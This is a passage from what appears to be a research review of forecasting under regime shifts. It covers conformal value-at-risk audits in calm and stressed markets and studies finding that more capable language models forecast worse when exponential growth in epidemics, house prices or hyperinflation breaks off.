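The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. Lower scores are better. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by the permitted miss rate of 0.10. If the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.04 and the outcome is 0.05, the score is 0.03 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.23. The score equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses for the p5 and the p95, so it rewards stating those two quantiles correctly.

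Here are the results for the funds on the 156 stressed days:

| Errors that set the cutoff | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 250 | 75.8% | 0.0261 | 0.0872 |
| Recent errors only, as many as the regime banks supply in total | 78.0% | 0.0287 | 0.0839 |
| Recent errors plus older ones from any regime | 77.1% | 0.0274 | 0.0855 |
| Recent errors plus the bank for the current regime | 84.8% | 0.0345 | 0.0736 |
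| Recent errors plus all older ones from the current regime | 90.1% | 0.0423 | 0.0688 |

The regime banks raise coverage by 9 points and make the intervals about a third wider. The interval score still improves, because the extra width adds only 0.008 while the penalty for misses falls from 0.061 to 0.039. On days with a VIX below 20, however, the intervals become slightly narrower, and coverage falls from 91.6% to 91.0%.

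The second and third rows are controls. Neither using a smaller set of recent errors nor adding old errors without regard to regime helps much. In a further control, with α fixed, Han and Lin used the oldest errors available, and coverage on stressed days was 76.1%, compared with 83.0% for the regime banks under the same conditions. So the benefit comes from using errors from similar markets, not just older ones.

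The timing also fits the memory explanation. The regime banks improved the interval score by 0.023 on the first five stressed days of a returning episode, but by only 0.005 on later stressed days, when the ordinary store had started to fill with errors from stressed days again. The banks had the better score in 10 of the 13 episodes for the funds and 9 of 13 for the stocks.

However, one of Han and Lin's comparisons suggests that keeping old errors may not be necessary. They took the usual set of the latest 250 errors and gave more weight to those that were recent or came from days with a similar VIX level. Coverage on stressed days rose to 90.1%, with an average width of 0.0428 and an interval score of 0.0636, the best of any design they tried.

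Some of that gain arises because the method automatically widens its intervals when the store has little relevant evidence. With weighted errors, the cutoff has to cover a weight of (1 − α) × (W + 1), where W is the total weight in the store. The added 1 hardly matters when W is 250. But if a crisis starts when the store contains only errors from days with a low VIX, W drops to about 11, and the cutoff moves from the 90th to roughly the 98th percentile of the weighted errors. Han and Lin also tested a version that largely removes this effect, and it still reached 86.7%, slightly more than the regime banks. Treating all stored errors alike therefore seems to matter at least as much as losing the old ones.

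### Other audits of market risk by regime

Several other studies check value-at-risk limits separately in calm and turbulent markets. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, applied the same adaptive update to 1% limits for the US stock market from 2018 to 2024 and sorted the days into fifths by recent volatility. Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, tested 5% limits for six funds and counted a day as stressed only when the VIX was unusually high and the fund was far below its recent peak. Zhong and Wu (2026), in *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring*, studied the same funds from 2023 to 2025 and counted the fifth of days with the highest VIX as stressed. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) covers 0.5% limits for a fund of US value stocks over ten years and counts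 the most volatile fifth of days as stressed.

The table shows how often losses exceeded the limits. Historical simulation takes the limit directly from past returns, such as the cutoff for the worst 1% of the last 500 days. CAViaR updates the limit each day from its previous value and the size of the latest return.

| Study | Source of the limit | Target | All days | Stressed days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
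| Schmitt | Historical simulation, adaptive update | 1% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Schmitt | GARCH, adaptive update | 1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Zhong | Historical simulation | 5% | 6.0% | 17.2% |
| Zhong | GARCH | 5% | 4.7% | 14.5% |
| Zhong | Past returns rescaled to current volatility | 5% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Zhong and Wu | GJR-GARCH | 5% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting* | CAViaR | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
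| *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting* | Shape of the previous day's price curve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting* | GARCH with a separate model of extreme losses | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Most of these results agree with Han and Lin, and the limits based on the price curve show especially clearly how errors on calm and stressed days cancel out. Losses exceeded these limits on 12 of 2,229 days, close to the intended 0.5%. None of these breaches fell on the 1,114 calmest days, when five or six would be expected, and six fell on the 446 stressed days, when about two would be expected. These counts are small, but the lack of breaches on calm days is enough by itself to reject correct coverage.

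How badly a limit fails under stress depends mainly on how quickly it adjusts to current volatility. Fixed limits are the extreme case. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports that breaches of fixed limits for an S&P 500 fund concentrate in the high-volatility regime. Limits set by historical simulation are almost as slow to respond. Limits that scale with current volatility do much better, and some show no clear failure under stress.

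The large gap Zhong found is probably bigger than a bank would see if it updated its models daily. Zhong's historical simulation uses two years of returns that end 378 trading days before the forecast, because Zhong set aside the more recent data for corrections. Its limit should have been higher under stress, but it averaged 1.4% on stressed days and 1.9% overall. The GARCH limits were also lower under stress, at 2.6% compared with 3.2%, although a GARCH model is supposed to raise them as volatility rises.

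Schmitt's GARCH results show the opposite pattern. In the calmest fifth of days, losses exceeded the limit 2.9% of the time, or about 10 times when three or four would have been expected. In the most turbulent fifth, they exceeded it only once. The miscalibration still depends on market conditions, but the limits are too low in calm markets instead of turbulent ones. One possible reason is that a GARCH limit rises only after a large move, so when the first shock follows a quiet spell, the limit is still low and the day still counts as calm. For 16 portfolios of US stocks, the average breach rate in the most turbulent fifth was likewise below target with GARCH (0.5%) and above it with historical simulation (1.6%).

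Zhong and Wu found only a mild gap, which could easily be chance. Across the six funds, about 52 of roughly 900 stressed forecasts had breaches (5.8%), compared with the expected 45. Their period was also mostly calm, so the top fifth of its VIX readings probably includes many days that Han and Lin would not call stressed.

Schmitt and Zhong also tested fixes, and both found that information about current conditions helps most when the original limits react slowly. Schmitt weighted past errors by age and by similarity to the current market. For historical simulation, this cut the breach rate in the most turbulent fifth from 2.3% to 0.9% and raised the average limit from 4.6% to 5.2%. GARCH limits were already strict enough in turbulent markets, so they didn't need the weighting there.

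Zhong compared two ways of using recent errors to correct a limit. A correction that does not depend on volatility lowered historical simulation's breach rate on stressed days from 17.2% to 7.8%, and one proportional to a volatility measure lowered it to 6.2%. Zhong then cut the volatility measure by 60% on stressed days, to imitate a measure that reacts too little in a crisis. Because the proportional correction depends on that measure, its breach rate rose to 8.7%, while the other correction's stayed at 7.8%.

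Two audits give little support to the idea that forecasts are always worst under stress. One of them, *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, compares forecasts of five-day volatility for funds and cryptocurrencies in calm, intermediate and stressed periods. Only two of the 15 models had their largest bias under stress, and neither bias was distinguishable from zero. Averages still hid some errors. For example, the neural network PatchTST had an average bias of almost exactly zero but forecast volatility 0.014 too high in calm periods. However, the stressed periods were no more volatile than the intermediate ones, so this was a weak test of what happens in a crisis.

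Ye and Borde (2026), in *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, checked 5% limits for 1,027 US stocks. With their best model, a statistical test rejected correct coverage for 11.9% of the stocks in high-volatility periods and 22.9% in low-volatility periods. We can't tell from these rates whether losses exceeded the limits more often in turbulent markets, so they don't necessarily contradict Han and Lin. The test rejects limits that are too cautious as well as limits that are too loose, and it rejects more often when it has more data. Over all dates together, it rejected correct coverage for 26.7% of the stocks, more than in either kind of period.

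## Forecasts of exponential growth that breaks off

Nobody knows the process that produces market outcomes, so it is hard to tell which feature of a crisis makes forecasts worse. Merrill and colleagues avoided this problem in May 2026 by generating their own data. They found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics where cases grew exponentially and then collapsed, but better forecasts of series that grew linearly and then dropped.

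### The simulated epidemics and their controls

Each of the 50 epidemics follows the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). Every day,

new infections = β × S × I / N

recoveries = γ × I

New infections move people from S to I, and recoveries move them from I to R. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people is multiplied by 1 + β − γ each day, so it grows exponentially. At the start of the outbreak, each case infects β / γ other people.

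Merrill and colleagues drew new values for every epidemic. The population is 100,000, 500,000 or 1 million, between 10% and 20% of infected people recover each day, and β / γ lies between 1.5 and 4. The outbreak starts with one to nine cases between day 10 and day 29. On a day between 70 and 149, an intervention permanently cuts β by 30% to 70%. The series is the number of new infections each day, with some random noise.

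The models received the first 60 days as bare numbers, with no indication that they described a disease. They then forecast five quantiles, from p10 to p90, for the daily count at seven dates between 30 and 210 days ahead. Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the CRPS.

The control series grow linearly and then drop. In one version the series then resumes its old trend, and in the other the drop is permanent. For each kind of series, the researchers ranked the models by average score and correlated the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

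| Growth | How it breaks | Models | Correlation with ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (epidemics) | Collapse | 27 | −0.62 |
| Straight line | Temporary drop | 30 | +0.61 |
| Straight line | Permanent drop | 27 | +0.70 |

The first two figures include Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers added to extend the range of abilities. Without it, the figures are −0.57 and +0.59.

Merrill and colleagues report inconsistent results for the temporary drop. In one appendix they call the correlation null at every horizon, while in another they report +0.52 with a p-value of 0.006. A slightly different set of models could explain the gap between +0.52 and +0.61, but not a null result. Their main inference still holds, because more capable models don't do worse on straight lines in either version, so a general trouble with sudden drops can't explain the result for epidemics.

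### Why recognising the growth can cost more than missing it

Merrill and colleagues' explanation is that more capable models are better at spotting exponential growth, and raise their upper quantiles to follow it but leave the lower ones unchanged. When the growth ends, the upper quantiles are far too high. The researchers call this overcommitment.

When exponential growth breaks off, a forecaster who expected it to continue can score far worse than one who used a cruder method. Suppose an outbreak has reached 1,000 cases a day and is growing by 26% a day. One forecaster projects that growth forward 30 days, which takes the count past 1 million cases a day. A cruder forecaster notices only that the count rose by about 200 since yesterday and extends a straight line to about 7,200. Each gives their figure as the p90 for day 30, but the outbreak is over by then. The pinball loss is 0.1 for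 each case by which the p90 is too high, so the first forecaster's loss is about 100,000 and the second's is about 720.

Extrapolating a linear trend well carries no such risk. If the series drops, the forecast is too high by roughly the size of the drop. This would explain why the correlation changes sign between the two kinds of series.

Some of the evidence supports this account. When Merrill and colleagues split the score by quantile, they found that capable models scored worse mainly at the p90. They also found that more capable models gave wider ranges in a strategy game and for historical measles counts, mostly because their upper quantiles were higher. The share of outcomes below the p10 hardly changed with capability.

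However, the word "overcommitment" suggests overconfidence, which the same measurements don't show. In the game and the measles data, the p90 was too low on average, and more capable models came closer to the right coverage. Lee and colleagues, a team that includes Merrill and Karger, later described the error in both settings as upper quantiles that are too low, but did not claim that the errors share an internal cause. Raising the p90 can bring coverage closer to 90% and still worsen the average score if a few forecasts are far too high.

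The ranking also depends on each model's mean score, so a single forecast of billions of cases can push a model to the bottom even if its other forecasts are good. Merrill and colleagues reply that huge overshoots are exactly the failure they want to measure. That is fair if the question is how much harm a forecast could do, but it means the correlation may reflect a few disastrous series more than typical performance.

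Some models mentioned a possible break while reasoning about a forecast and then discarded the idea. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and Boppana, 2026) suggests a possible reason. When language models had to answer before writing any reasoning, their early answers largely matched their final ones. Removing an influential source from the prompt often changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. If the models in the epidemic experiment work the same way, doubts raised in their reasoning may come too late to affect the forecast. But the study used models with extra training in forecasting, so this is only a conjecture.

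Missing context also explains part of the inverse scaling, which weakened but did not disappear when Merrill and colleagues told the models what the simulated series represented.

### Four versions of Llama 3.1

The models in the main comparison come from different companies and differ in many ways besides capability. To vary one thing at a time, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta lets anyone download. Two have 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and two have 405 billion. At each size, one version is the base model, trained only to continue text, and the other has also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

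Base models don't reliably answer in a set format, so the researchers did not ask for quantiles. They gave each version the 60 numbers and had it continue the series ten times, much as Pele and colleagues did with market returns. They then calculated the CRPS from the ten continuations. All four versions forecast the same 100 epidemics and the same 100 straight-line series, this time without a drop.

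The table gives the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

| | 70B base | 70B post-trained | 405B base | 405B post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, median | 190 | 230 | 680 | 23,000 |
| Epidemics, trimmed mean | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Epidemics, mean | 26,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁵⁴ |
| Straight lines, median | 5.3 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
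| Straight lines, trimmed mean | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Straight lines, mean | 6.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Post-training made the error at least ten times as large on 41% of the epidemics at 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405 billion, but on none of the straight-line series. Increases this large were more common at longer forecast horizons, rising from no epidemics at 16 days to 27% at the smaller size and 51% at the larger at 90 days. The base model's median error also rose with size, from 190 to 680.

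The three averages differ by so many orders of magnitude because exponential growth compounds. A count growing by 26% a day for 210 days ends up about 10²¹ times as large. If one series out of 100 has an error of 10²⁴, the mean is 10²², even if the other 99 forecasts are perfect. The size of that error doesn't affect the median, and it doesn't affect the trimmed mean as long as only a few series have errors that large.

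The median and trimmed mean together show how widespread the failure is. At 70 billion parameters, post-training barely changes the median but multiplies the trimmed mean by about 360, because a large minority of forecasts explode. At 405 billion, the median also rises 34-fold and the trimmed mean is still implausibly large, so exploding forecasts are no longer confined to a few series.

The exact size of the largest errors means little, since nobody would act on a forecast of 10¹⁶ cases in a population of at most a million. Some continuations sped up beyond anything in the simulations. The fastest outbreak that the parameters allow grows by 60% a day, which would turn a million cases into only about 10⁴⁹ after 210 days. The share of series with a tenfold increase and the researchers' significance tests are more informative. The tests rank the differences between paired series, so extreme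 values get no extra weight.

We can't tell from the comparison which part of post-training makes the forecasts worse, because Meta's process combines instruction tuning, training on human preferences, safety filtering and work on the format of answers, and Meta has not released the intermediate versions. Merrill and colleagues label the effect "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in their tables, but they explain that the label covers all of these steps.

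Another possible cause is the task format, since assistant models normally receive instructions in a chat and here they got a bare list of numbers. If the format alone were the cause, the post-trained versions should also have done much worse on straight lines, and they did not. The format could still matter specifically for exponential series. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the same effect when the models state quantiles.

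### The missing control

The title of the problem, growth that breaks off, names two ingredients, and the experiments separate them only in part.

| | No break | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth | Post-training and size have little effect (Llama) | More capable models do better |
| Exponential growth | Not tested | More capable models do worse |

The controls show that a break alone is not enough to produce inverse scaling, but they don't show that a break is necessary. Merrill and colleagues left out exponential growth without a break. They reasoned that if the failure requires both exponential growth and a break, such a series should show no inverse scaling and would add nothing.

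That argument assumes the result of the missing control, a test on unbroken growth. Even when growth continues, a small error in the estimated rate can make a long forecast badly wrong. If a series grows by 26% a day and a forecaster estimates 27%, the forecast is about five times too high after 210 days. If more capable models did better on unbroken growth, the break would explain the reversed ranking. If they did worse there too, the cause would be exponential extrapolation itself rather than the change in regime.

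The Llama comparison has a broader version of the same problem. It compares epidemics that grow exponentially and then collapse with straight lines that do neither, so it can't separate the effect of exponential growth from the effect of the collapse.

Most of the outbreaks also probably stop growing because the disease runs short of susceptible people, not because of the intervention. With every parameter in the middle of its range, the SIR equations put the peak in daily cases at about day 66, before the earliest possible intervention on day 70. Over the full ranges, the equations suggest that most outbreaks peak before their intervention, and about a third peak before day 60. Merrill and colleagues describe the 60-day history as the rising phase, but unless they removed the series that peaked early, some histories already included the peak.

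Most of the epidemics slow down, peak and fall towards zero over several weeks, while the straight-line control series drop suddenly from a steady trend. The controls therefore differ from the epidemics in how the growth ends as well as in its shape, so they are less closely matched than they seem.

Every epidemic in the experiment ends, so a forecaster who leaves a 10% chance of continued growth scores worse for it in all 50 series and never benefits. Whether 10% is too high depends on how often growth of this kind continues in the cases where people would use the forecast, which can't be learned from the simulation. Reasonable people could disagree about this for a forecast 30 days ahead. There is much less room for disagreement at 210 days, because hardly any real quantity could grow by 26% a day for that long.

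The experiment is good evidence that more capable models lost more when exponential growth ended. It does not directly show that their probabilities were worse calibrated. Testing that would require comparing each stated quantile with the share of outcomes below it, in a set of series where growth sometimes continues.

### The models tested, and newer ones

Merrill and colleagues evaluated 29 models from seven companies, ranging in capability from GPT-3.5 Turbo (ECI 114) to Gemini 3 Pro (ECI 153) and Claude Opus 4.6 (ECI 155). Each correlation includes only models that gave a usable forecast for at least 80% of the series.

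That rule sets a lower limit on ability. Besides Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers tried two other small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which gave usable forecasts for only 66% and 69% of the epidemics. The models often began describing how to build a forecasting model instead of stating quantiles. The negative correlation therefore applies only among models that can do the task, and it isn't evidence that a very weak model is safer than a strong one.

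Most of the models in the epidemic experiment also ran at their lowest reasoning setting. To check whether this mattered, Merrill and colleagues gave three of the most capable models more time to reason, but only on a sample of real measles seasons. The correlation on that sample changed by less than 0.03 at the longest horizons.

A newer model has already overtaken the most capable ones in the panel. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scores 155.6 on the index maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on Epoch AI's list in June. That gap of about seven points is nearly as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

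Inverse scaling has faded with newer models before. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 competition, identified eleven tasks on which larger language models did worse. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that performance on many of these tasks recovered in even larger models. Merrill and colleagues argue that their case is different because the most capable models they tested are among the worst performers and show no sign of a recovery. But a recovery could begin in models more capable than those, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun of the epidemic experiment with newer models, or a reply to it.

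Lee and colleagues ran the closest thing to a later test, which included seven models with a higher ECI than Claude Opus 4.6. They simulated outbreaks among 5,000 people, gave the models a report on the first 20 days, and asked how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 and day 60. More capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.75 across 24 models (95% interval 0.49 to 0.88).

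This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the task differs in several ways that could matter. The report identified the series as an epidemic and gave the disease's parameters. The longest forecast covered 40 days instead of 210. The population was only 5,000, so a sensible forecaster would not make the million-case overshoots that dominate the scores in the earlier experiment. The test also included only four simulated outbreaks, with two forecast dates each.

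The result fits the idea that capable models handle exponential growth well when they know what limits it. But the models did not always use that information fully. Only seven of the 24 beat a forecast that Lee and colleagues made by running the SIR equations forward from the figures in the report.

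## The same test on epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

The simulated epidemics all collapsed because Merrill and colleagues designed them to. To see whether real events give the same result, they also tested the models on historical records of COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation, measles and influenza. More capable models made worse long-range forecasts for all of these except influenza.

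As before, the models saw only numbers and gave five quantiles, which the researchers scored with the CRPS. A negative correlation again means more capable models forecast worse.

| Data | Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation with ECI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases per day | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 (−0.78 to −0.19) |
| House prices | 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 (−0.82 to −0.40) |
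| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes in 10 countries | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 (−0.82 to −0.25) |
| Measles cases per week | 1,339 state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 (+0.33 to +0.85) |
| Measles cases per week | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.03) |

The number of models behind the first three correlations is unclear. The paper's text gives 30 for each, but its list of usable forecasts has 28 for COVID-19, 28 for house prices and 26 for hyperinflation. The difference matters little for COVID-19, because the correlation with 28 models is −0.49.

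### Booms that had already ended

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three datasets because growth had already stopped in each, so they could test how models handle such a break. For house prices, the history covers the 60 months up to December 2005, near the top of the US housing boom, so a forecast 36 months ahead is for December 2008, in the middle of the crash.

As with the simulated epidemics, this choice makes high forecasts look worse than they would in general. Prices kept rising for the three years after December 2000, so if the history had ended then, a forecaster who expected further rises would have scored well. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these three datasets can't show how often models would fail like this in real use.

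All 19 metropolitan areas went through the same national crash, and all 60 countries went through the same pandemic, so the datasets contain far fewer independent events than series. The confidence intervals don't account for this, because the researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing new sets of models from the same panel while keeping the historical series fixed. The interval for house prices therefore suggests that a similar set of models would also show inverse scaling on this crash, but it gives no information about a different housing boom.

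Merrill and colleagues adjusted the hyperinflation scores for the scale of each series but mention no such adjustment for COVID-19. If the COVID-19 scores are in cases per day, a few countries with the largest outbreaks could largely determine how the models rank.

### Measles seasons of every severity

The measles data avoid part of the selection problem because Merrill and colleagues kept every state-season with enough data and a peak of at least 50 cases a week, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. A state-season is one state's weekly counts from July to the following June. The data come from Project Tycho, a collection of historical US disease reports, and cover 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962, ending just before the first measles vaccine.

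The models received 12 weeks of counts, from the late-summer low into the early part of the rise. More capable models forecast better at 2 weeks ahead, but were no better by 8 weeks and were worse at 16 and 20 weeks. Most of the change comes from the upper quantiles. The correlation between capability and performance falls from +0.63 at 2 weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks for the 90th percentile, and changes much less for the 10th.

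However, the selection is not completely neutral. Lee and colleagues pointed out in November 2026 that the researchers used the complete season to choose starting points before the peak. Someone forecasting during a real outbreak wouldn't know the peak was still to come.

Many of these forecasts also may not test a break in growth. If a season's low point is in early September, the history ends in late November and the 20-week forecast is for mid-April. Measles in the United States usually peaked in spring, so many of the forecasts are probably for the peak rather than the decline after it. In fact, the models' typical error was to forecast too few cases.

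More capable models still scored worse on average. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to the models' higher upper quantiles, which improved scores in severe seasons but worsened them by more across the many routine ones. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, far more than any state reported in a single week.

Some of the worst failures came from less capable models. DeepSeek-V3, which has an ECI of only 137, was one of the models with an average score above 100,000. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the panel, scored between about 500 and 650 at 16 weeks, but on a smaller sample with prompts that named the disease. Three versions of Mistral Large, with an ECI of 128 or 129, were among the models with the best scores in the main test, about 390 to 420.

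When Merrill and colleagues left out those three Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks weakened from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.34). The correlation stayed negative whichever company's models they left out. They then sorted the 28 models into 16 groups of closely related releases and repeatedly picked one model at random from each group. All 10,000 random panels gave a negative correlation, with a median of −0.41. So the direction of the measles result is fairly robust within this panel, but its strength depends on a few models.

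### Influenza

Merrill and colleagues ran the test on two influenza datasets to check whether the effect would appear in any disease data. One came from a US surveillance network for flu-like illness and covered ten regions over five recent seasons. The other included only the years between 1919 and 1951 that had explosive epidemics. Neither dataset showed inverse scaling. The correlation was +0.14 on the recent data (27 models, p = 0.50) and +0.22 on the historical data (7 models, p = 0.64).

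The recent data, which cover 27 models, are reasonable evidence against an effect as strong as the one for measles. The measured correlation of +0.14 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to +0.5. The historical data rule out very little because they cover only seven models, which gives a range of about −0.6 to +0.8.

The researchers think this is because influenza cases don't grow enough before they start to fall. Even in its most explosive historical epidemics, the median overshoot was only about threefold, much less than in the worst measles outbreaks.

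But this explanation adds the condition that growth must be large, and Merrill and colleagues did not say in advance how large. Before testing either disease, they had specified only that the effect should appear when growth is faster than linear and may break off. Influenza epidemics fit that description, since they grow exponentially at first and then decline. The researchers could test the added condition directly by simulating epidemics that differ only in how far cases rise before the break.

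### Whether it helps to know the subject

A model given only numbers can't use its training on epidemics or housing markets. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with prompts that included the country and start date for COVID-19, and the index and city for house prices.

| Data | Change in correlation after naming | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.88 | Reversed, from −0.49 to +0.39 |
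| House prices | +0.86 | Rose above zero |
| Measles | +0.36 | Weaker but still negative |
| Simulated epidemics | +0.24 | Weaker but still negative |
| Hyperinflation | 0.00 | No change |

Some of the change on house prices may come from a different mix of models, because four of the less capable models gave too few usable forecasts once the prompt named the city.

A general warning in the prompt that the current trend might or might not continue helped less than naming the subject. The correlation was about the same as without the warning for COVID-19 (−0.60) and hyperinflation (−0.50). For house prices, it weakened to −0.26 and was no longer statistically significant.

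#### Knowledge or memory?

The country and date indicate that the numbers describe an epidemic, but they may also let a model recall what happened instead of forecasting it. Every model in the panel trained on text written after 2020 could have been trained on accounts of how COVID-19 developed in that country. The same risk applies to house prices, since the training text of a model trained after 2008 almost certainly covers the US housing crash. Lee and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of tests on past events, because a model's parameters may already contain the outcomes.

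The simulated epidemics offer a partial check, because they have no outcomes for a model to remember. Naming the subject raised the correlation by only 0.24 for these epidemics, compared with 0.88 for COVID-19. We would expect such a gap if much of the COVID-19 increase came from memory. The gap does not prove this, however, because a country and a date also supply legitimate information, such as population size and the likelihood of a lockdown.

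Another measles test suggests that general knowledge helps too. Merrill and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, which explained that the series showed the course of a communicable disease in a population. It did not name measles, the state or the year, so a model would have had difficulty looking up the answer in memory. Among 23 models, the correlation changed as follows:

| Horizon | Bare numbers | With the sentence about a disease |
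|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| 16 weeks | −0.45 | −0.27 |
| 20 weeks | −0.50 | −0.08 |

Telling the models that a series described an outbreak removed most of the inverse scaling at 20 weeks but only a fifth of it at 12 weeks. Better rankings don't imply better calibration. In their later reanalysis, Lee and colleagues found that the upper quantiles were still much too low when the prompt identified the data.

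Memory can't explain the negative correlations found when models saw only the numbers. More capable models are more likely to recognise a series from its numbers, and recognising it would improve their forecasts, so memory would make inverse scaling harder to find. But memory could explain why forecasts improved when models were also told the country and date. A health agency asking about a new outbreak can give the model those details, but there is no outcome for it to remember, so the improvement could be much smaller than it was for COVID-19.

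#### Hyperinflation

Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, and Merrill and colleagues argue that this was not because the models lacked knowledge. They asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and the models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable model in the study, identified all 12.

Both misses concerned Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, which the models accurately described as an economic boom. The currency did not collapse until late 1997, after the forecast date, so the break in this episode was the start of a crisis, whereas the experiment is meant to test the end of one.

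The questions are also a weak test of the relevant knowledge. A forecaster who learns that a country had a hyperinflation learns mostly that prices were rising very fast. To forecast the break, a model needs to know when the inflation ended, or at least how long such episodes usually last, and the researchers did not ask about either. A model could answer every question correctly and still have good reason to extend the trend.

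At least one model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote when forecasting Brazilian prices from the hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989 that inflation "could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". Its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Overestimating the monthly growth factor by 39% produces an error of that size after 48 months of compounding.

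The researchers picked out this single example, but it shows that the error can extend beyond the upper quantiles to the median. A forecaster who takes a currency reform seriously could reasonably leave the p90 very high, but should lower the median if the reform is likely. Opus mentioned the possibility of a reform but didn't give it enough weight to bring the median anywhere near the outcome.

### Other forecasts of epidemics and conflicts

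Outside finance, nobody else appears to have published a test of language models' probabilities that separates calm periods from crises. Several studies come close, but they use yes-or-no answers or single numbers, or leave the forecasting to another program.

In the most relevant study, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether armed conflict would escalate in 22 countries. Escalation meant that deaths over 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. The test set has 660 cases, and Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event.

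Both models often gave the same answer for a country regardless of the month, which can't help anyone tell its calm months from its dangerous ones. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage, although it happened in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage and missed all five escalations.

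Nemkova compared the models with a simple statistical formula that used recent deaths and events but not the country's identity. The comparison uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of escalations that received a warning.

| Forecaster | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Formula based on recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama, country and period only | 0.374 |
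| GPT-4o, country and period only | 0.333 |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.333 |
| Llama, with recent event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with recent event counts | 0.168 |

Nemkova concludes that the models rely on a fixed impression of each country, which overrides evidence about recent events. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. In the first test the models received no recent data, so they couldn't notice a change. In the second they received three months of event counts, but the formula also had the number of deaths and how it had changed over the last two weeks. Nemkova didn't test the models on the counts with the country's name removed, which would have shown whether the name was the problem.

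Giving models a country's name helped them forecast COVID-19, perhaps because they had memorized the outcome. If Nemkova is right, the name can hurt forecasts of conflicts by leading a model to base its answer on the country's reputation.

Most work on epidemics has used language models in other ways. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) had a model forecast the next week's COVID-19 hospitalisations in 60 Pennsylvania counties from the previous eight weeks. The model did not consistently beat simple methods such as repeating the last value. But each forecast was a single number, and they grouped results by a county's average number of patients, not by whether cases were surging.

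*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) covers the rise, lockdown and decline of a COVID-19 wave in autumn 2020. GPT-4o mini predicted how people would change their contact with others, and a conventional epidemic model used those predictions to forecast hospital admissions. During the 2025–26 US respiratory season, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues ran a live test of forecasting software written and improved by a language model. The software produced the probabilities, so the results don't show how well the language model itself judges uncertainty.

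Much better evidence exists on how conventional forecasts perform in a crisis. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts by research teams. The share of actual case counts that fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges dropped below 50% during the growth phases of three waves, including Omicron. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 because of repeated failures like these.

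Looking only at weeks in which cases turned out to grow quickly inevitably lowers coverage somewhat, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A forecaster with calibrated 95% ranges misses 5% of all outcomes, so its coverage could fall below 50% only in a group that makes up less than a tenth of the forecasts. Most teams also had coverage well below 95% over the whole period, so their ranges were unreliable even on average.

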